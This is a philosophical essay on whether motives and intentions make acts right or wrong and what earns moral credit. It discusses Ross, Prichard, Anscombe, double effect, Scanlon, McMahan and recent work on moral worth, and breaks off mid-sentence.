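In 1939 Ross expressed surprise that so many philosophers had objected to this separation. He quoted Mill's remark that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action, and said that on this point utilitarianism "joins hands with Kant". But he and Mill disagreed about what makes acts right, and about what counts as a motive. Ross describes a debtor who repays a loan to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation, and he treats this plan as a bad motive for doing his duty. By the reasoning in Mill's footnote, the plan is part of the debtor's intention and makes the repayment a different act.

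### Joseph's oysters

H. W. B. Joseph, another Oxford philosopher, thought Ross had separated the act from its motive when neither can exist without the other. He described three men who each eat a plateful of oysters. One likes the taste. Another loathes oysters but does not want to hurt his host's feelings. The third eats them so that a neighbour he dislikes will not get a second helping. Joseph said these are "three different acts", and that without the motives only bodily movements remain.

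Ross replied that Joseph had overlooked what each man sets himself to do, which is distinct from both his motive and his movement. All three men set themselves to eat the oysters. Ross agreed that nobody sets himself to do something without a motive, but he argued that we can still consider the act separately, just as we can study a musical note's pitch even though no note has pitch without loudness. This answers the claim that separating act from motive is a mistake in principle, but it leaves open whether rightness belongs to the act alone.

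Joseph said that it does not because he thought an obligation must depend on something good. Often that good lies in the results, but sometimes keeping a promise does no more good than breaking it, and in those cases he looked for the good in the motive. He also thought that spending money on a friend is better than spending it on one's own amusement because it expresses affection.

Ross tested this with a choice between two acts. One would give a great deal of pleasure to many people and a little pain to someone the agent dislikes, and he knows he would enjoy causing the pain. The other would give much less pleasure and hurt nobody, and he would do it from pure benevolence. If motives help to make acts right, he must weigh the purity of his motive against the pleasure the others would lose. Ross thought that people instead ask which act would do more good for others. That seems right, and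 a person who chose the less helpful act to keep his motives pure would look rather self-absorbed.

Joseph eventually gave up much of his position. He admitted that when a person acts only from duty, the motive cannot explain why one course is right, because the motive would be the same whichever course the person chose. He suggested instead that keeping a promise is right because it belongs to a way of life that is better for a community than the alternatives. Ross objected that we have to know that people should keep promises before we can tell that such a community is good.

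### Prichard and the driver on the side road

In 1930 Ross agreed with Moore that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts. If someone has promised to return a book and posts it carelessly, but it arrives, he has done his duty. If he packs it carefully and the post office loses it, he has not done his duty, although his action is morally better than the careless one.

H. A. Prichard changed Ross's mind with a 1932 lecture, "Duty and Ignorance of Fact". Ross summarised it in a second chapter that he also called *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939). Prichard imagined a driver about to turn from a side road onto a main road. If duty depends on the facts, the driver has a duty to slow down only if traffic is coming. If he slows down and finds the road empty, he should conclude that he had no duty to slow down, which hardly anyone would think. On this view, nobody could ever know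 that she had a particular duty either, since nobody can be certain what an act will cause.

Prichard concluded that duty depends on what the agent thinks likely. But it seemed odd that someone's thoughts about an act could make it obligatory, whatever the act was really like. He answered that the obligation is a property of the person rather than of the act, since the act may never take place. It is not odd for a fact about a person to depend on what she thinks.

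He added that we are only ever obliged to set ourselves to do something. A man who does not know that he has become paralysed can try to move his arm exactly as he did the day before, and he can do no more. As Ross put it, nobody has a claim to have his life saved, only a claim that someone exert herself to save it, so the failed rescuer did all that the drowning man could demand of her.

Ross now distinguished three things that an agent might have a duty to attempt:

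- what best suits the actual circumstances;
- what would best suit the circumstances if they were as she believes;
- what she thinks best suits the circumstances as she believes them to be.

Suppose there is a rope on the bank that the rescuer has not seen. It is right in the first sense to throw the rope, and right in the second to dive. If she mistakenly thinks she owes it to her family to take no risks, it is right in the third sense to stay where she is.

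Ross chose the third sense. He argued that people must be able to do their duty believing that it is their duty, and that someone who follows a mistaken conscience is less blameworthy than someone who goes against it. This implies that a sincere persecutor does his duty. Ross answered that such a person should be ashamed of his mistake, and that everyone should consider the facts as fully as time allows. But much of his case for the third sense is about blame, which Moore had separated from rightness. Prichard's example of the driver supports only the move from the first sense to the second.

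Ross still did not make motive part of duty. A man can set himself to repay a debt from conscience, from fear of a lawsuit or from spite, and Ross thought he does the same duty each time. He now said that "the nature of what is intended in an act" makes it right or wrong, which is close to Mill's footnote. But the third sense does not fit Mill's example very well. Ross noted that if someone acts without thinking about duty, her act cannot agree with her view of her duty, because she has no such view. A paid rescuer who thinks only of the money therefore does what is right in the first two senses, but not in the third, which Ross had come to consider the most important.

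## Whether motive or intention can make an act right or wrong: the debate since 1958

Sidgwick defined intention to include every consequence the agent foresees. In 1958 the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe rejected this definition as plainly mistaken and blamed it for much of what she disliked in English moral philosophy. She thought it mattered a great deal whether a person aims at a harm or only foresees it. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether that difference can make an act wrong or only shows something about the person who does it.

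### Anscombe's prisoner

Anscombe imagined a man who is responsible for supporting a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he was tired of paying, and also bad to stop in order to force someone else to do something. Now suppose he must choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he could not support the child. If he is just as responsible for a side effect as for something he aims at, going to prison is as bad as deserting the child deliberately, and the disgraceful act may look like the lesser evil. Anscombe thought that someone who reasons this way will soon consider only consequences, and will do much worse things when he expects little harm from them.

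She added that he will have an excuse if he turns out to be wrong, because he did not foresee the harm. Her own rule was that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions and get no credit for the good ones, but are not responsible for the bad consequences of good actions. By this rule, the failed rescuer is not responsible for the two deaths, and a man who rescues his enemy in order to torture him gets no credit if the enemy escapes.

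To apply the rule, we have to know which actions are bad before we look at how they turned out. Anscombe relied on the Jewish and Christian teaching that nobody may do certain things, such as killing the innocent, whatever the consequences. She pointed out that all the best-known English academic moral philosophers since Sidgwick had theories that allowed killing the innocent for a large enough good. She named their outlook "consequentialism" and included even Ross, because he allowed weightier considerations to override the duty not to harm the innocent.

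In *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, Cremaschi objects that Anscombe misunderstood the history of utilitarianism. Her point about excuses also seems unfair to Sidgwick, who could blame a person for not foreseeing what she ought to have foreseen. Her example of the man with the child is better. Most people would not say that he deserts the child by going to prison, and Sidgwick's definition gives no easy way to explain why. But the explanation need not be about his intention. Perhaps he has a better reason for leaving the child without support than a man who is tired of paying.

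### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction that Anscombe defended is central to an older Catholic doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he does not intend the death and uses no more force than he needs. In one standard formulation, a person may do something that she expects to have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

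1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not her means of producing the good one.
4. She has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

In *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Cavanaugh (2014) explains that natural lawyers, who base morality on human nature, use double-effect reasoning for hard cases in which innocent people die. This lets them keep an exceptionless ban on killing the innocent. People who reject absolute bans can hold a weaker version, on which a harm that someone uses as a means is harder to justify than one she merely foresees. On either version, even an unintended harm needs a justification. For example, a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain.

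The standard example involves two bomber pilots. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, has them make exactly the same movements with the same results. Both are fighting for a just cause, and both bomb a military facility knowing that the explosion will also destroy the children's hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, and the children's deaths do not contribute to his plan. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy government will surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to kill them. Under the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber may go ahead if the military gain is great enough, but the terror bomber may not. Both pilots ultimately want to win the war and differ only in how they intend to win it.

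Defenders of double effect have also used it to distinguish heroic sacrifice from suicide. They say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan asked what we would say if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade. We would surely say that the person who shoved him intended the harm as a means of saving the others. The soldier's own plan seems no different, since he too relies on his body to absorb the blast. His act may be permissible just because the life he gives up is his own. The case of the failed rescuer raises no such problem, because her drowning did nothing to help the man.

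Critics call the general difficulty the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to an agent's means that it seems artificial to call them side effects. Warren Quinn tried to avoid it by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The terror bomber, unlike the tactical bomber, involves the children in this way. But the soldier also deliberately involves himself, so Quinn's version does not explain why heroic sacrifice is permissible.

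### Whether the pilot should look inward

McMahan recalls that until about forty years before he wrote, most moral philosophers accepted that intention can affect what is permissible. When he helped edit the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read submissions by junior philosophers that dismissed double effect in a footnote. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made some of the most influential objections.

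Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb the facility. If the answer depended on his intention, we would have to tell him that he may if he would be aiming at the facility, but not if he would be aiming at the children. She thought it absurd that he should decide by "looking inward" for his intention, when the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the war and the people below. She also described Alfred, who wants his wife dead and buys what he believes is poison, though it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought he may surely give it to her.

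Her explanation was that people confuse two questions, whether someone may do a thing and whether doing it shows that they are a bad person. A doctor may hate a dying patient and enjoy giving him a lethal dose of painkiller that he wants and needs. That is a serious fault in the doctor, but it would be strange to make the patient wait until a kinder doctor came on duty.

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon agreed with Thomson about these cases but thought her explanation incomplete. In his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a symposium with Jonathan Dancy, he noted that the doctor's fault lies in her ultimate end. It is much less clear that accepting a death as a means shows a worse character than accepting it as a side effect, so a judgement of character may not explain why people condemn only the terror bomber.

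Scanlon proposed that people use moral principles both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. A critic can rightly complain that he treated the money as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because the promise gave him a decisive reason to keep his word, whatever he was thinking about.

He applied this to a hospital where five patients need organs and a sixth will die without a certain drug. If the doctors withhold the drug, the sixth patient's organs will save the five. Nearly everyone thinks that the doctors must treat him. But if the five needed the drug instead, and there was only enough for them or for him, the doctors could let him die. Scanlon held that the cases differ because a competing need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to treat a patient, while a need for the patient's body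 does not, rather than because the doctors intend his death only in the organ case. He based this on his contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. He thought people could reasonably reject a principle that made their organs a common resource, though he admitted that he had no full defence of this.

Scanlon treats bombing similarly. On his account, killing civilians in war can be justified only by a military objective, and demoralising the survivors is not one. A raid that does nothing except kill civilians is therefore wrong whatever the pilot intends. But this does not condemn McMahan's terror bomber, who hits a real military target. Scanlon said that such a raid is permissible if it would be permissible simply as an attack on the target. If we think that the terror bomber must not drop his bombs, we disagree with Scanlon about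 whether the raid is permissible, not only about why.

Scanlon developed the argument into a book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008). McMahan reports Scanlon's example of a woman who saves a man she hates because, if he died now, his heir would have more money to spend on a political campaign against her. Scanlon rejects the suggestion that she ought to save him for a better reason. He argues that permissibility applies only to options a person can choose between, and nobody can choose what to see as a reason. Since she may certainly save him, she may save him for the reason she has.

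### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

McMahan thinks this last argument does not refute the view it attacks. People who believe that intention matters need only say that nobody may act for a wrongful reason, and wanting to limit a rival's campaign funds is not wrongful. Neither is the paid rescuer's hope of a reward, though it is unimpressive.

He also thinks that Scanlon's claim about choice would excuse too much. Suppose a man could save a woman's life with almost no effort or risk, and the only reason to do it is that she needs help, but her need does not strike him as a reason. If he cannot choose to see it as one, then he cannot choose to save her, and on Scanlon's view he seems to do nothing wrong by letting her die. That can't be right, because we condemn him for failing to think about her properly. So what people can come to see by thinking seems to bear on what they are permitted to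 do.

As for the pilot, McMahan points out that people usually form an intention after working out what is permissible, so they have no intention to find by looking inward. The terror bomber, however, already has a plan, and it isn't absurd to tell him not to carry it out. But we don't have to stop him. If a commander can choose only between an incompetent tactical bomber and a skilled terror bomber, McMahan thinks the commander may send the terror bomber for the sake of the mission, although the pilot will be acting wrongly. Likewise, the patient whose doctor hates him can have his painkiller at once.

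McMahan says the question about Alfred has no single answer, because what is permissible given the facts may not be permissible given what an agent believes. Alfred's belief would be a problem even if he loved his wife, since he would then have good reason not to give her something he thought was poison.

These replies show that intention could matter without leading to absurd advice. But if the terror bomber changes his reason and drops the same bombs, the same children die. Frances Kamm argues that the victims therefore have no complaint about his intention.

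McMahan answers with an example in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could shoot the murderer, but you are not required to, because your gun's recoil would break several of your bones. You then realise that the victim's organs could save several other people, but that the murderer might damage them. So you shoot the victim in the head yourself, breaking your bones. He would have died anyway and is no worse off, yet most people think that you had no right to kill him. So a person can have a claim against someone's acting in a certain way even when it leaves him no worse off. But the example concerns what you do to the victim, and a critic can accept it while denying that your thoughts also matter.

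The debate over Scanlon's explanation has continued. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) discusses two more pilots, invented by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. An altruistic terror bomber kills civilians only to end the war and reduce the total number of deaths, ignoring the money she stands to make. A selfish tactical bomber hits a munitions factory and does not care about the civilians nearby. The selfish pilot seems to deliberate worse, yet under double effect the altruistic pilot is the one who acts wrongly. Lippert-Rasmussen takes this as evidence that believers in double effect are not just mistaking bad deliberation for wrongness.

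Wołk agrees with Ralph Wedgwood that Scanlon attacked only an absolutist version of double effect, but he argues that Scanlon's own theory would survive even if the attack failed. That seems right, because contractualism allows principles that mention intentions. Scanlon had admitted in 2000 that it would take a more general argument to show that intention never makes an act wrong. Wołk is less convincing when he suggests that double effect would excuse a man who drinks too much at a party and causes an accident on the way home. The doctrine's fourth condition requires a serious reason for any harm or risk he foresees, and wanting another drink is not a serious reason.

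### Insincere friends and deliberate insults

Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that Scanlon let intention count in two main ways. An intention can help to predict what someone will do next, which is enough to condemn the torturing rescuer if he is likely to carry out his plan. It can also affect an act's "meaning", which is the significance that the agent's willingness to do it for that reason has for the people involved.

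Insincere friendship is an example, as when a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health because he hopes to inherit her money, and she is generous to him because she believes him. In Scanlon and Dancy's symposium, Scanlon also described someone who confides his troubles to a friend, not knowing that the friend finds them ridiculous and plans to put them in a comic novel. The friend's intention makes it wrong to let him go on talking. But Scanlon thought that the basic wrong was taking advantage of a false belief, and that intention mattered only because the false belief was about the friend's intention.

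This works well for false friends, who deceive someone. It works less well when the victim knows what is going on. Lillehammer imagines himself telling your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in disgust. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but he tells it purely to humiliate you. He thinks this reason is part of what makes the act a humiliation, and that calling it one is enough to explain why it is wrong. Scanlon could say that the real wrong is the pain it causes. Lillehammer replies that you might be so used to his bullying that you feel nothing, and could still think he had wronged you.

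Discrimination raises the same issue. Scanlon explained the wrong of racial discrimination partly by its insulting message, but he also thought it crucial that many people share the attitude, so that its victims lose important opportunities. Lillehammer doubts that this explanation covers a single act. An official may be entitled to ask for someone's papers, but if he asks only because he enjoys his power over her, she can reasonably think that he wrongs her and that his reason for asking is part of why.

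These are the best cases for the view that a reason can make an act wrong. In each, the act communicates something, or at least expresses an attitude towards the victim. Pulling a man out of a river does not usually depend on expressing anything, so these cases give little support to the idea that the paid rescuer acts wrongly.

### Jack at Chartres

Consequentialists can judge motives as well as acts by their effects. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) considers the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. The paper shows that the most useful motives can lead someone to act wrongly according to act utilitarianism, which requires the act with the best consequences.

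His example is Jack, an art lover on his first visit to Chartres cathedral. Jack is so eager to see everything that he stays all day and spends some of the time on a choir screen he does not much enjoy. As a result he misses dinner, drives for hours in the dark and struggles to find a room. He would have done better to leave earlier, and he knows it. But if he had cared more about making the best use of his time, he would have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. His enthusiasm does more good than harm, even though it leads him to stay too long.

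Fred Feldman later put numbers on the case, which Skidmore (2017), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?*, reproduces:

| Jack's motive | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see everything | 10 | Stays: −2 | 8 |
| To maximise utility | 5 | Leaves: 2 | 7 |

The first motive is better, with a total of 8 against 7 for the second. But once Jack has had his enthusiastic morning, leaving would bring the total to 12, so it is wrong for him to stay.

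An act utilitarian might say that Jack should cultivate whatever motives are most useful. Adams answered that what motives people should try to have is a different question from what motives they should have. He imagined Martha, who tries conscientiously to develop livelier interests and always fails, and Mary, who has always had them. Martha may have acted as well as she could, but a motive utilitarian has some reason to say that Mary has lived better.

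Adams found it plausible that Jack does nothing wrong, and thought this was a reason to let an act's rightness depend partly on its motive. He suggested that a motive utilitarian could adopt "conscience utilitarianism", the view that an act is a duty if and only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would not trouble Jack about the choir screen, but it would object to shoplifting even when it did little harm. Conscience utilitarianism is close to the account of wrongness in Mill's fifth chapter. Adams doubted that any purely utilitarian account of motives was correct, since a general's bloodthirstiness remains a bad motive even when it happens to be useful.

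Feldman tried to remove the conflict by asking which whole courses of life are open to Jack that morning. Jack ought to do whatever he does in the best of these lives, which also contains the right motives. If his enthusiasm makes it impossible to leave early, the best life available includes staying, and he acts rightly. If he can leave early, the best life is one in which he is enthusiastic in the morning and changes his motive in the afternoon.

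Skidmore objects that the first answer confuses being unwilling with being unable. Jack could walk out of the cathedral at any time, but he doesn't want to. If people could do only what their motives might lead them to do, "ought" would imply "might" as well as "can". Skidmore gives the example of Angela, who is lazy, malevolent and incapable of improvement. She drives past a toddler drowning in a wading pool. Given her motives, she will certainly not stop, so on this reasoning rescue is not an option for her and she does nothing wrong. Feldman's second answer avoids that result, but it requires Jack to drop his enthusiasm at the right moment, which people can seldom do.

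Skidmore would rather accept that good motives sometimes lead to wrong acts. Derek Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing" and gave the example of Clare, a mother whose love for her child leads her to benefit the child when she could do more good for a stranger. Adams worried that such cases make wrongdoing trivial. Skidmore replies that a rational person cares about truth without minding if she misremembers the date of a fire at Chartres by a year, and that a good person can be equally relaxed about small losses of utility. This reply is reasonable in Jack's case, but less so in Clare's if the stranger's need is serious.

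### Motives that change the sum

Adams's argument does not change the act-utilitarian test. In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik asks whether motives can change the result of that test. He begins with an argument that philosophers often make on Mill's behalf, though he attributes it to Mill only hesitantly. According to this argument, a motive is one of an act's causes, not a consequence, so it is already in the past when the agent acts and cannot affect whether the act is right.

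Sverdlik's first objection is that consequentialists have to count any value in the act itself, because choosing the act brings that value into the world. If some motives are good in themselves, as Moore believed, they can add to the total. Suppose that S and T can each do X or not. S has no motive of any special value, while T would do X from a motive worth 3 units:

| | S does X | S does not | T does X | T does not |
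|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the act itself | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Value of its effects | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

S ought not to do X, because 12 is more than 10. T ought to do it, because 13 is more than 12. The effects are the same for both, so only the motive makes the difference.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not very attractive. T gives up 2 units of benefit to act from a finer motive, a choice of the sort Ross thought nobody would defend. If her motive is a love of doing right, as in Sverdlik's example, the account also looks like Hume's circle, since X is then right only because she is moved by the thought that it is right. Sverdlik himself finds theories that give motives value of their own less plausible than ones that do not.

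His second objection does not depend on such a theory. A motive continues to guide how a person carries out an act after it has begun. Someone who kills for money will take the victim's wallet, while someone who kills for revenge may leave it. People also care why others do things for them, even when the acts look the same. So two acts of the same type can have different effects because of their motives.

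Sverdlik's example is a grandmother with two teenage grandchildren. S visits because she enjoys playing cards with her. T visits only from duty, dislikes it and cannot hide the fact. The numbers are units of happiness:

| | S visits | S stays away | T visits | T stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandchild | 10 | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| Grandmother | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | −10 | 5 |

S ought to visit, because 20 is more than 5. T ought to stay away, because −10 is less than 5. Sverdlik adds that T might still be obliged to send her grandmother an affectionate card. In this case the sense of duty, which Kant prized above every other motive, helps to make a visit wrong.

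The example depends on T being unable to hide her feelings. If she hid them so well that her grandmother enjoyed the visit as much as one from S, the visit would be worth −5 + 10 = 5, the same as staying away, and she could do either. A defender of Mill could therefore say that the visit is wrong because it is so unpleasant, and that T's motive only causes the unpleasantness. Sverdlik can accept this, because he needs only to show that a different motive would have made a visit right, and he has given a believable case in which it would.

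This revises Mill's unqualified statement about motive in the main text of *Utilitarianism*. It is less of a challenge to his later footnote, where he allows that a motive matters when it changes the act. T's sulky visit is arguably a different act from her cousin's cheerful one. The case of the hospital patient is harder to reconcile with the footnote, because he is less glad of the visit once he learns that his friend came only from duty, although the visit itself was the same.

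Sverdlik expects such cases to be rare and mostly limited to personal gestures. He accepts Mill's claim about the drowning man. The man might be disappointed to learn that his rescuer wanted money, but his disappointment would have to outweigh the value of his life to make the rescue wrong.

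## What earns credit for a right act: accounts of moral worth since 1979

In Schiller's joke, a man who enjoys helping his friends must learn to despise them. He does nothing wrong by helping them gladly, but if only acts done purely from duty have moral worth, he earns no credit until he stops enjoying it. Most philosophers who have written about moral worth since 1979 agree with Kant that someone like the paid rescuer earns no credit. They disagree about which motives do earn it, and many want to give some credit to the man who likes his friends.

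### Duty alongside affection

Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that Kant might have had two kinds of credit in mind, which he compared to military records. A battle citation honours someone who did her duty against strong opposing desires. A fitness report certifies that she was fit for duty, whether or not she had such desires to overcome. As Isserow (2022) explains in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, Henson allowed that an act done from both duty and sympathy can have moral worth, provided that duty alone would have been enough. Schiller's man can therefore like his friends and still earn credit for helping them, if duty alone would have led him to help.

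The battle-citation model gives no special support to the motive of duty. Isserow's earlier paper, *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* (2020), points out that sympathetic people also have to overcome competing desires. Someone who longs to help others may still have to resist a wish to spend her money on herself.

Barbara Herman objected in 1981 that Henson's mixed motives leave too much to luck. An agent's sympathy may agree with her duty on one occasion but lead her to act against it on another. Tal and Tierney mention Herman's example of a person who kindly helps someone struggling with a heavy painting, unaware that she is helping an art thief. Herman held that an act has moral worth only if the agent has an interest in its rightness, so that it is no accident that she acts rightly. The agent may feel sympathy at the time, but duty must be the only motive she acts on.

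If duty and sympathy would each lead someone to dive in, and she dives in, it is hard to see how only one of them could have moved her. Kantians reply that a feeling is only an incentive until the agent chooses it as her reason. Isserow thinks this doesn't answer Schiller's original complaint, even if the psychology is right. The man in Schiller's example is now allowed to like his friends, but he still gets no credit if he helps them because he likes them.

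Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty with the case of a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. The man saves his wife, but only after reflecting that saving her is permissible in such situations. Williams thought the man had "one thought too many". If moral worth requires duty to be among a person's reasons, some of the most admirable rescues seem to earn less credit than they should, or none.

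Marcia Baron gave duty a background role. On her account, a person can help a friend out of love and still act from duty, if she is committed to not acting on that love when doing so would be wrong. Isserow considers two ways this commitment might work. It could be a filter, so that the person goes ahead only if she judges the act permissible. Or it could stay inactive, like a sleeping bodyguard, until something suggests that the person is about to act wrongly.

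The filter excludes too many people. Devoted parents may give up a great deal for a child without asking whether it is permissible, and might have done the same even if it had meant breaking a more important promise. Isserow thinks they deserve credit if the sacrifice is in fact right. Under the filter, they would get none, and neither would kind children, who may not yet understand much about duty.

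The bodyguard avoids this problem but usually does nothing during the act, so it is unclear how it can explain the credit. Isserow compares it to a student who leaves all the work on a joint project to his partner, then assures her that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Nobody would give him part of the credit for that. Requiring a reliable bodyguard is also demanding. In another of her examples, a thoroughly selfish man hears a child crying in a building that is about to collapse. He is tempted to leave the rescue to someone else, but he goes in out of compassion. His commitment to morality is weak, yet this rescue seems greatly to his credit.

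Baron can reply that she is more interested in a person's conduct over a lifetime than in single acts, and Isserow accepts that a higher standard is reasonable for conduct over a lifetime. But Baron's question is then close to Mill's question about the worth of the agent, and her reply doesn't help to distinguish the selfish man's rescue from the favours he does to advance his career.

### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

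In 2002 Arpaly distinguished an act's moral worth from its moral desirability, which covers whether the act is right, how serious a wrong it is if not, and whether it is the best act possible. Desirability affects how much credit an agent can earn, but motives matter too, as her two Oxfam donors show. A Kantian judges desirability by whether a universal law would permit the act, and a utilitarian judges it by the act's consequences. A utilitarian can still care about motives as much as a Kantian does when judging moral worth.

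She quotes Mill's footnote and suggests that his "moral estimation of the agent" could include what the agent deserves for a particular act. This is a generous reading, since Mill was probably thinking more of the agent's general disposition, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

Arpaly uses Kant's shopkeeper, whom she calls the prudent grocer, to ask what makes a right act accidental. The unreliability of his motive can't be the whole explanation, because if some invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to fair prices, he would do right every time and still earn no credit. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* because he loves scandal, and so picks a very good book for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes it good.

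Her own account has two clauses:

- An agent deserves moral praise for a right act if and only if she did it for the reasons that make it right.
- Other things being equal, she deserves more praise the deeper the moral concern that led her to act.

Arpaly uses "moral concern" to mean concern for what actually matters morally, whatever the agent believes about it. She defends this view with the example of Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron does what is right because he believes it is right, but Arpaly gives him no credit, since Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

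Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, can't do it when he gets the perfect opportunity, and decides that he must be a bad boy. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck was merely too soft-hearted to see a man in chains, and Arpaly agrees that, if so, he earns no credit. But she thinks we can also read the novel as showing that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without putting it into words. If that is why he can't turn Jim in, he acts for the reason that makes it right to help, and he deserves praise even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

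The clause about depth explains why Huck deserves more credit than the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels would in a superficially similar case. Goebbels wrote in his diaries about attacks of compassion, which he considered a weakness and overcame fairly easily. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if his reason is the same as Huck's, he acts on it only because he is tired, so he earns almost no credit. Arpaly also uses depth to give a different explanation of why Kant's grieving philanthropist deserves so much credit. His concern for other people was strong enough to survive his grief, and duty need not have replaced sympathy as his motive.

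Julia Markovits defended a similar view in 2010. In the version that Tal and Tierney quote, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. The degree of moral worth depends on how far the two sets overlap. Markovits counts only reasons that the agent cares about for their own sake, which excludes someone who responds to a friend's need in order to impress a third person.

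The reasons that give an act moral worth need not be the most basic ones in a moral theory. Markovits argued that, on any plausible theory, preventing a child's pain and early death is a reason to run into a burning house, so a rescuer can act for the right reason without knowing which theory is true. She accepted that even someone with no moral beliefs could act with moral worth. She also wrote that "We all have our breaking points", so the rescuer need not be someone who would act well under greater pressure.

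### Acting because the act is right

Other philosophers think that this gives credit for acts that are right only by accident, which it should exclude. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if it is motivated by both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right. Zoë Johnson King's 2020 account requires that the agent deliberately do the right thing. An agent can do this by trying to do what she believes is right, even if she doesn't know that it is.

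Tal and Tierney illustrate the dispute with a professor who rightly gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic. If she does it to get good evaluations, everyone agrees that she earns no credit, because the same motive could have led her to inflate their grades. The dispute arises if she does it because she cares about her students, but thinks she is acting wrongly because she is breaking university policy. Arpaly would praise the professor, as she praises Huck. Sliwa and Johnson King would say that she has still done right by accident, since caring about people can also lead to wrong acts. Johnson King grants that such concern makes her character more praiseworthy, but denies that it earns her credit for acting rightly.

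Johnson King rejects the knowledge requirement because people can deserve credit for succeeding even when success was very uncertain. The dutiful rescuer swims into a strong current without knowing that she will get the man out, and it would be odd to deny her credit for that reason if she succeeds. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, mentions that Sliwa could be defended by saying that the right act in such cases is simply to try. The rescuer knows that she is trying, and Prichard had already argued that nobody can have a duty to do more than that.

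Isserow doubts that an act must be deliberately right to be non-accidentally right. She describes a young philosopher who thinks her excellent papers are mediocre. The philosopher isn't deliberately writing excellent papers, but their excellence is no accident, because it comes from her ability. Isserow suggests that a right act is similarly non-accidental if it comes from the agent's moral competence, and that responding to someone's need can show as much competence as responding to duty. This is a good answer to Johnson King, although it is harder to say what moral competence is in someone like Huck, whose feelings are much better than his principles.

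The best-known objection to acting because something is right comes from Michael Smith, who wrote in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice, and how their children and friends are faring. Caring only about doing what one believes to be right, he argued, is "a fetish or moral vice". Arpaly later argued that a person committed to doing whatever is right, when for all she knows that might be maximising the beauty of ducks, deserves no praise for her commitment.

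Isserow replies that such a person barely has the idea of a moral duty, since anyone who has it knows roughly that morality concerns what people owe one another. She imagines a second Finn, whom she calls Schmuck. He has read some moral philosophy and concluded that slavery is wrong, but he cannot get rid of his childhood contempt for black people. He helps Jim only because he wants to do the right thing. She thinks he deserves praise because he questioned his feelings, saw that they were bad and overcame them. The example is plausible, since many people who sincerely believe in equality have prejudices they must struggle against.

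Singh adds that the charge of fetishism is fair against someone who cares only about whether her acts are right, not why, but that people can care about rightness without being obsessed with it. That seems correct. The charge would apply to a rescuer who would have been just as content to learn that she had no duty to dive in and could watch the man drown, but few people with a sense of duty are like that.

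### Accounts that combine the two motives

Isserow concludes that an act can have moral worth either because the agent was moved by its rightness or because she was moved by whatever makes it right, and that neither motive is better in itself. She does not think that having both always earns more credit. If someone needs to borrow the airfare for an important job interview, a friend who lends it at once seems more praiseworthy than one who also stops to weigh the moral merits of the loan. And if Schmuck had warmer feelings towards Jim, he would have had less to overcome, and he might still deserve praise, but for something else.

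Tal and Tierney also think that both motives count, but they argue from blame. Philosophers have written mostly about credit for right acts and little about the discredit people earn for wrong ones, which Tal and Tierney call "moral counterworth". They argue that a person's attitude to an act's wrongness and her attitude to the facts that make it wrong can each affect how much discredit she deserves, and that credit probably works the same way. The torturing rescuer, for instance, deserves blame for wanting his enemy to suffer, and he would seem worse if he also relished the thought that it was wrong. They cite Susan Wolf's suggestion that people have firmer intuitions about blame because undeserved blame is an injustice, while undeserved praise is usually harmless. But someone could accept what they say about blame and still think that credit is different.

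Singh requires both motives and a particular connection between them. He argues that neither is enough alone:

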